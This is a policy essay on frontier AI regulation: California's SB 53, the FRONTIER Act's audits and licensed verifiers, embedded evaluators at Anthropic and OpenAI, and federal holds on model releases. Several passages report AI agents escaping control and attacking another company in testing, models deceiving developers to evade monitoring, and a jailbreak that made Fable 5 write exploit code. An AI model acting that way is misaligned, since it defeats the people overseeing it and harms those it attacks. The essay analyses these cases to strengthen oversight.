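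For a company with $12 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum European penalty would be $360 million. Penalties under SB 53 would reach that amount only after 360 separate violations, each penalized at the $1 million maximum.

### SB 53 since January 2026

Just over a month after SB 53 took effect, its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said it was too soon to judge whether the law worked. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* noted that the Office of Emergency Services had yet to release its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details to use in the meantime.

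Developers have revised their policies since then, but it is hard to tell how much the law influenced the changes. Google DeepMind's framework became more detailed, while Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so weakening the policy didn't necessarily change what the law required of the company. Anyone who wants to know what a company has promised may now have to compare two documents and determine which a court would enforce.

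The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, a review published on 10 November 2026, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. The law relies on companies, which know most about the technology, to design their precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while officials check their claims. The review calls the law "a critical first step" and says that California will need better evaluators and enough information on serious incidents. It adds that the state still has to settle several questions, including how detailed frameworks should be. One of the review's writers has joined Anthropic, and another now works for the Office of Emergency Services.

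The statute should have specified how detailed a framework must be. SB 53 gives no agency the power to reject a vague framework, so officials can encourage companies to add detail but can't easily make them. The attorney general could sue over a framework that omits one of the ten required subjects, but would have a much weaker case against one that covers all ten in general terms.

The public also has little evidence to judge the law by. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports on incidents, but only in combined, anonymous form. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

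California Attorney General Rob Bonta doesn't appear to have used SB 53's penalty clause yet. He sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in mid-November 2026, but the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

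OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, and objected that the lawsuit seems to single it out for something every major laboratory has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta might prefer older laws because of how SB 53 is worded. Under the Act, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack is not known to have hurt anybody. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each part of that definition. The complaint also seeks an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI runs its tests, while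 SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine.

The most serious known incident of SB 53's first year may not have been covered by the law's reporting requirement. A law meant to gather evidence should at least require a report when an AI system breaks into another company, even if nobody is hurt.

### Why a binding promise gets vaguer

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, as Google did under the EU's disinformation code. AI frameworks already commonly use the phrase "may consider", which a court cannot enforce.

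Suppose, with invented figures, that a company wins $3 million a year in business from careful customers by promising 200 hours of expert testing. Each year it sees a 20% chance that a rushed launch will make it break the promise, and it expects to be caught if it does. If the fine is $1 million, the promise has an expected cost of $200,000 a year, so the company leaves it in its framework. If the fine is $20 million, the expected cost is $4 million, more than the promise brings in, and the company's lawyers will want to replace "200 hours" with "appropriate testing".

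The larger fine might instead persuade the company to plan its launches better. If it could cheaply cut the chance of a breach to 10%, the expected cost would fall to $2 million and the promise would again be worth making. Fines work as intended when a promise is easy to keep, but they most discourage companies from making ambitious promises they aren't sure they can keep, which may be the most valuable ones.

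The simplest remedy is to set minimum requirements for what a framework must contain. The law could require a framework to name, for each danger, the threshold, the test, the test conditions, the action that follows a bad result and the person who decides. It could also provide that phrases like "may consider" and "where appropriate" don't satisfy the requirement. This would make frameworks much easier to check, but a company could still describe a weak test in precise detail.

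A legislature could also limit a company's ability to weaken its framework. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change after making it, and requires a justification but sets no standard for it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than 30 days after its first warning about the model, so a company could in principle weaken its framework, release a model and only then publish the change. The attorney general might argue that the old framework applied until the company published the new version, but the statute doesn't settle this.

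A stricter clause might read: "A developer may not weaken its framework until 60 days after publishing the new text and its reasons. The old text shall continue to apply to any model whose training began before publication." This would stop a company from weakening a rule because a model had failed it.

Developers can reasonably object that some changes that look like weakening are improvements, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its fixed tests. The law could let a company replace a test immediately if an outside reviewer agreed that the new one was at least as demanding. But a company that knows it can't easily take back a promise will be more careful about making it, so limits on weakening have some of the same perverse effect as large fines.

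If the state sets the standards, a company can't lower them by writing a vaguer safety framework. State standards would also protect careful companies from competitors that promise less. But companies could decide that meeting the minimum was enough, and if the state set the standards badly, it would impose the same mistake on every company.

It would probably be best to impose large fines for violating the state's minimum requirements. A company that met the minimum but broke a stricter promise of its own would have to disclose and explain the failure promptly, and would be fined only if it hid the failure or lied about it. Ambitious promises would be less binding than under SB 53, but companies would have less reason to remove them.

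### California's recommendations of 18 November

California is considering a move from company rules to state standards. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main change would be for the state, rather than companies, to set baseline standards and for independent testers to check models throughout training, development and deployment.

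CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists more of the details. The state would

- set standards for safety, security and transparency, with reference to national and international ones,
- cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expand what companies must report,
- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees,
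- require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and
- require developers of large systems to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency.

Officials could also order a shutdown themselves, and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These proposals would restore several parts of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, including outside testing and the ability to shut a model down. They would also reverse some of the concessions that got SB 53 passed, such as its exclusion of contractors from whistleblower protection. Wiener predicted in February that audits might return under the next governor, but they were proposed again slightly before then.

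The recommendations address companies' incentive to write vaguer promises by requiring them to meet the standards whatever their frameworks say. But the standards don't exist yet, and they could be vague too, for example if the state only required companies to test "adequately". The summary also doesn't set a pass mark for any danger, so it is unclear whether a developer could release a model that did badly in testing.

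It is unclear who would have to comply. The governor's office refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, describes requirements for major developers of advanced models. The difference would matter a great deal to a start-up that adapts a small model for dentists. A short list of duties for all developers, with fuller testing for frontier models, would be easier to defend than a single standard.

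These recommendations will become binding only if the legislature passes them, and members could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The companies that narrowed SB 53 will presumably try to narrow its successor too, and a federal law could preempt it.

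### Use inside the company

A duty that begins at release does nothing about accidents like the Hugging Face attack, or about a model that sabotages its developer's work before release. It may even make matters slightly worse, because a company can put off a demanding release test by keeping its best model to itself, where the model can still speed up the development of the next one.

SB 53 covers more than a release rule would, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. A large developer must write and follow a framework that describes how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company.

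The reporting duty is weaker, because the developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that makes no assessment may have nothing to send. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from California's public records law, although an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Some secrecy is sensible, because a description of how a model might escape could help somebody steal it. But outsiders can't tell whether any company warned in its summaries about the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI.

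The EU's AI Act has a different gap. Article 55 covers risks from developing a model, and the Code of Practice has companies assess risks both before and after release. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the rules work best for models that a company intends to sell. A company that never sold its most capable model in the EU could keep using it internally without owing these duties.

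SB 1047's duties would have started the earliest, before training. California's new recommendations also cover training and development, and go further by proposing limits on using AI to build AI.

Moving the trigger earlier creates a practical problem, because a developer can't show that a model is safe without running it. A law therefore needs one rule for the period until testing is complete and another for afterwards. Until testing is complete, it could require the developer to keep the model in an isolated environment, monitor it continuously and show that the isolation works. The test results would then determine how widely staff could use the model and which systems it could reach.

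A law could say: "A developer shall not connect a new frontier model to the internet, to its own production systems or to the training of another model until it has tested the model for cyberattack and for attempts to evade control, and has put in place the safeguards that the state requires for that result." This clause restricts what the model can reach, which matters more inside a company than the number of people using it. A single automated agent with access to the training code could do more harm than a thousand employees using the model to edit emails.

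The clause alone wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents and the isolation failed. The rule for the period before testing therefore has to require proof that the isolation works. This requirement would slow research somewhat, because developers often test many versions of a model during training. A legislature could reduce the delay by letting a company approve one secure environment for many versions, as long as none was much more capable than those it had already tested there.

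Enforcement would be harder than it is for releases, because only the company knows when an employee first gives a model access to the training code. California's proposal to make developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development would give officials one number to examine, and a sudden rise would be a good reason to question the company. Officials would still need someone inside the company, or with access to its records, to check the answers.

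## Who checks that developers comply

A company's reports about its own models help officials only if someone can check whether they are true. This work is often called "auditing", but it includes three separate jobs. A compliance auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. An adequacy reviewer judges whether the framework would keep the danger low enough if the company followed it fully. A model evaluator tests what the model can do.

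A company can do well on one of these checks and badly on the others. If its framework promises only a short multiple-choice test of the model's biology knowledge, and the company runs that test, a compliance auditor would find no violation. An adequacy reviewer would still call the framework poor, and a model evaluator might discover that the model can help a novice make anthrax.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy review | Model evaluation |
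|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Records, logs and the people who made the decisions | The same, plus unredacted risk reports and research staff | The model with its safeguards on and off, its reasoning and sometimes its training data |
| Skill | Ordinary auditing with technical help | Judgement about the dangers and about how AI companies work | Specialists in biology, hacking or AI behaviour |
| Time | Weeks, once a year | Months, then regular updates | Days to months for each model |

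The times are rough estimates, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives some idea of the scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out as they work. The report covers the month to 16 March and came out on 19 May, 64 days later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, so a review at METR's pace would have finished after the launch.

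Reviewers who judge adequacy also need documents that the public never sees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic gave METR for its review of one argument in Anthropic's February risk report: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill requires more outside checks for larger developers. Developers in the lowest tier need none, while large developers must hire an auditor every year. Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

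The U.S. House text limits the yearly audit to compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describes any material departures and examines its internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the access to records, systems and staff that is reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read documents on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

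The bill contradicts itself about how much of an audit report officials see. One clause gives the Under Secretary only the redacted version, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. Congress should keep the second clause, because an official who sees only what the public sees can't tell whether the redactions were justified.

The licensed verifier judges whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and precautions are adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally. It reports to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the verifier has seven days after that to give an opinion on whether the fixes are enough. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must report that within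 seven days. The reporting schedule isn't tied to releases, so a company could launch a model between two reports.

The verifier applies a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Precautions meet this standard if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will bring benefits worth $100 billion, and a verifier estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance that it will help start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the deaths would cost $100 trillion. The expected loss is then $50 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. If another verifier puts the chance at 1 in 500, the expected loss is $200 billion and the model fails.

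Nobody can currently estimate such a chance to within a factor of four, so the choice of verifier could decide the result. The standard also has no upper limit on risk, so a profitable enough model could pass while exposing people to a danger they would never have accepted. Many of them would get little of the benefit.

### Losing a licence, and ignoring a verifier

To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the plan proves misleading, if the methods become obsolete, or if the verifier loses its independence or departs from the plan in ways that seriously impair its work. The verifier also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

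This gives verifiers a good reason to record problems. It may also produce very long reports, because each extra recommendation protects the verifier if something goes wrong. The licence matters a great deal because victims have almost no other way to punish a careless verifier. They could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

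However, the developer can apparently do very little in response to a damning report. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for very large developers that fail to hire a verifier, deny it access or don't answer its report, but no fine for rejecting its advice. The Under Secretary must set rules on when corrective action is compulsory, which could close some of this gap. Otherwise officials can do little until the danger is imminent, when they could issue an emergency order. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

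The start date has a loophole too. Very large developers must hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. An administration that disliked the law could license nobody, and the duty would never begin. If it licensed only one verifier, with room for one client, the deadline would apply to every very large developer, and all but one would break the law through no fault of their own. Congress could instead start the duty on a fixed date and excuse any developer that can show every licensed verifier turned it away.

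The bill had made little progress by early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought the pieces of his AI package could go to a floor vote together in December. Instead, Trahan spent November reworking the bill. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

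Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so unless this one passes before January, somebody will have to reintroduce it. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee in the next Congress, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

### Illinois, California and a government reviewer

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. If the FRONTIER Act became law in mid-2027, large developers would have until mid-2028 to hire their first federal auditor, so the state and federal audits would start at about the same time. Obernolte and Trahan wrote the July version of the bill to preempt the Illinois law, among others, which would leave developers with only the federal audit. But Broadband Breakfast reports that more protective state laws would survive under the version Trahan outlined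 on 19 November. Illinois could then keep its audit if it was stricter than the federal one.

Two California bills of 2025 dealt with the organisations that check developers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over harm the model caused. This would have given them a strong incentive to take part, but also to choose a lenient certifier, and a victim could have lost a case because the certifier had made a mistake.

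Under AB 1405, a more modest bill, AI auditors would have to enrol in a state register, and people could report misconduct by anyone on it. The register would show officials how many auditors there are and which ones repeatedly attract complaints, though being listed wouldn't prove that an auditor is competent.

According to amuse, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that outside audits alone aren't enough. A public agency doesn't need to please the companies it reviews, it can use classified information, and lawmakers can more easily give it legal powers. But it would compete for the same scarce specialists while offering government salaries, and a president could pressure it to favour one company or approve everything. An agency could also hire licensed private evaluators and make the final judgement itself.

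| | Who checks | What they do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | An auditor the company hires | Compliance audit | A weak framework can pass |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | A licensed verifier the company hires | Adequacy review | No set fine for ignoring the advice |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor | Yearly audit from 2028 | Federal law may displace it |
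| California's SB 813, as introduced | A private body the state approves | Voluntary certification | Rewards lenient certifiers |
| California's AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register | Whatever the client orders | Enrolment doesn't prove skill |
| Gottheimer's proposal | A government agency | Review of advanced models | Staffing and political pressure |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders whom the company admits | Whatever the two sides agree | The company can end the access |

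### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Such a test comes too late to prevent damage during internal use, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. The test also can't reveal weaknesses in the company's monitoring and procedures, and much of the danger depends on these. Apollo is paid for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack supports it.

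Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since acted quite differently.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy, as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company while doing other significant business with it. Accenture was an odd first choice because Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, lists independence among the things an evaluator needs.

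The same update announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR will publish its results. This looks much closer to what Amodei promised, although Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show that METR may not be able to publish everything it learns.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four assessors' tasks:

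- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and judge whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish findings too.

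These projects are short and narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. The Apollo team will get code, training results and unfinished versions of models, but only for agreed questions, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unflattering. It can also limit the evidence that Apollo publishes to support its conclusions.

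In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

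Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He seems right on both points. An employee can ask a colleague what went wrong last week, but Apollo's team can do so without involving OpenAI only if the colleague is on the approved list.

### When the company pays and chooses its checker

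Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to grade those securities, and could switch agencies if they disliked a grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

The FRONTIER Act bans fees that depend on the result, but verifiers would still have a reason to be lenient, because they want to keep their clients. The rating agencies had the same incentive, even without a bonus for each good grade. Fathom hopes verifiers will compete and improve their methods. They may, but as long as developers choose among them, they may also compete by being easy to work with.

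An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues describe changing the rules for about half of 473 factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a common fund and repeating some measurements to catch false ones. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

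Congress could copy most of this. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a registration fee. A larger fee could pay for verifiers, and the Under Secretary could assign them and rotate them every few years. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, which could serve as the spot check. Random assignment helps less when there are only three or four verifiers, and a political appointee could abuse the power to assign them. A published lottery among qualified verifiers would reduce the risk of abuse.

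### When access depends on goodwill

An evaluator who relies on a company's permission has a reason not to annoy it. The company doesn't have to threaten anything, because everyone knows it can decline to renew a pilot. Its employees may also become nervous about talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the dispute alone could make other staff more cautious.

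A legal right of access solves much of this. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can ask for unredacted documents and for access to systems and staff, and must report any serious limit on what it could see. The bill would be stronger if it also let verifiers interview any employee in private. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the sponsors' June draft protected employees who report problems. The summary of the act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no such protection, so Congress would have to restore it to this bill or pass it in another.

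Until there is such a law, evaluators can insist on the right to disclose the limits on their evaluations. Apollo negotiated this right with OpenAI and calls it "meta-transparency". It doesn't give Apollo more evidence, but it lets readers tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

### Too few people, and the cost to smaller developers

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people with employee-level access also receive the large volume of documents that employees do, and whatever they don't have time to read goes unreviewed.

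A law would worsen the shortage of qualified reviewers. If six companies reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier and each needed 15 full-time reviewers, verifiers would have to find 90 people who understood frontier models and had no financial ties to the industry that employs most such people. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one mistake in its methods could affect judgements of two leading developers. A regulator would also hesitate to revoke the licence of a verifier that nobody could replace.

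The bill lets verifiers hire specialist subcontractors, and requires the Comptroller General to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence. Those are sensible steps, but they won't train more evaluators. Public money for training and salaries would do more to increase the supply, and would also make evaluators less dependent on the companies. A law could also phase in the duties, starting with the models that have the most worrying results in short tests for dangerous abilities.

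For smaller developers, waiting for an auditor is probably a bigger danger than the audit fee. A company at the bottom of the Act's large tier could have revenue of only about $17 million a year, and a $2 million audit (a hypothetical price) would take 12% of that. But to be in the tier, the company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so the audit would add only about 0.6% to its annual AI spending. If every competent auditor were busy for nine months, though, the company would break the law every day it waited and could be fined up to $1 million for each day. Bigger companies would presumably have booked first. Giving an extension to any company that can prove it tried to hire an auditor would do the public little harm.

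### Tests without an agreed science

Financial auditors work from shared accounting rules, but AI evaluators have few shared rules for testing models. Two competent, honest teams could give the same model different tests and different numbers of attempts, and reach opposite conclusions. The FRONTIER Act lets each verifier propose its own methods. This avoids writing a bad test into law, but it gives developers a reason to look for the verifier with the easiest tests.

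One remedy is to have different bodies set the standards, run the infrastructure and carry out the evaluations, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy urge in their Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator. A standards body could decide what counts as a fair test of whether a model could help with biological weapons. Another organisation could run the secure computers on which every evaluator tests models, so that developers wouldn't have to send their weights to several small nonprofits. The evaluators would only run the tests, so they couldn't make a model pass by rewriting the standard. Smaller developers might gain most, since they could use shared equipment instead of building their own. Shared infrastructure would need very good security, because a thief who got in could reach several companies' models.

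Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the developer state a specific safety claim, which the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove. An evaluator can't establish that a model is safe in general, but may well be able to establish, for example, whether monitors covered all internal use of the model in October. But a developer could offer only claims it expects the evaluator to verify, so the evaluator should be able to add some of its own.

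### What an auditor should ask about a staged release

An auditor can check whether a company based a staged release on evidence without settling every scientific dispute. The auditor should ask for:

- the dated results of every relevant test, including runs that the company abandoned;
- a digital fingerprint of the version tested, and of the version released;
- the test conditions, such as which safeguards were on and how many attempts the model had;
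- the thresholds, with proof that the company set them before it saw the results;
- the plan for each stage, including what would have delayed the next one;
- what the early users reported, and who read it;
- the decision record, with the names of those who decided, the date and the documents they had in front of them;
- dissenting views, and the replies to them;
- a list of anything the company withheld from the auditor.

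Suppose a company tested version 14 of a model on 2 June, approved the release on 5 June and shipped version 17 on 10 June. The company may have fixed only a few bugs between those versions, or it may have trained the model further on code and made it better at hacking. The auditor should ask what changed and whether anyone repeated the hacking tests.

If the file contains no dissent about a model near a threshold, the auditor should interview some of the testers without their managers. The auditor should also check when the company set the public launch date. If it did so before the first testers reported, and had no finding in mind that would change the date, it released the model in stages but didn't use the stages to decide anything.

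## Who may delay, restrict or block a release

An auditor who thinks a company is about to release a dangerous model can report the danger, but someone else needs the authority to stop the release. Congress has never passed a law giving any official this power over AI models. In June 2026 the federal government still forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own.

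### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went to everyone. At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

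The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the bypass. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known.

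Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all of them could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But officials also had the Amazon report and could have run the same comparison, and the government never published evidence against Anthropic's finding.

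The government eased the restrictions in stages. It let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought this about the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the models had to stay off the market for so long.

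Besides the repair, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes early access for government testers, staff to help them and computing power for their research. These commitments may be good ideas, but Anthropic made them while the government controlled whether it could sell its best product.

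### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used export control law, which it normally applies to things like advanced chips. It can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that a certain kind of export now requires a licence. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

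Export law can apply inside the United States. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in Chicago, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The government's case therefore depends largely on whether someone who asks Fable 5 a question and reads the answer has received the technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that giving users access to the model counts as an export, because they never see its weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could answer that users can extract some of a model's abilities by distillation, as Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program,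 though with difficulty, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still exempt finished programs.

The letter was also weak because one of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order applied to foreigners from every country.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal framework at least plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped somebody build a cyberweapon might count as technology. That would support a ban on certain answers, but a ban on all foreign use is harder to justify. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which it would probably not have needed to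 do if the law already covered such use.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the legal question could come up again with the next model.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to begin the release of GPT-5.6 with a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" abilities.

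OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the model was below the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that in tests on two web browsers it found flaws but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The company said it had shared the participants' identities with the government and didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Sam Altman did not object to extensive testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

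CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

Accounts differ on whether the government approved that release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", because Executive Order 14409 makes review voluntary. Yet a week earlier Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI had some legal freedom to refuse the request, but the government had just shut down a competitor's models.

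Even people who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model have reason to dislike this precedent. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim as writing that the Anthropic order was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". OpenAI also had no published standard to meet.

### Designing a hold

A developer knows its model best and can act fastest to hold it back, but it loses money by waiting. A government agency doesn't profit from the release, but a president can pressure it. Judges are harder to pressure, though few of them know much about AI. One sensible compromise is to let an agency impose a short delay on its own but require a judge's approval for a longer one.

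The law must then say what the agency has to show to justify delaying, restricting or blocking a release. The Fable dispute was partly about whether to count all the harm a model could do or only the harm beyond what other models already make possible. If Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers. But a test of added harm, like a safety framework that measures risk against competitors, gets weaker with every careless release.

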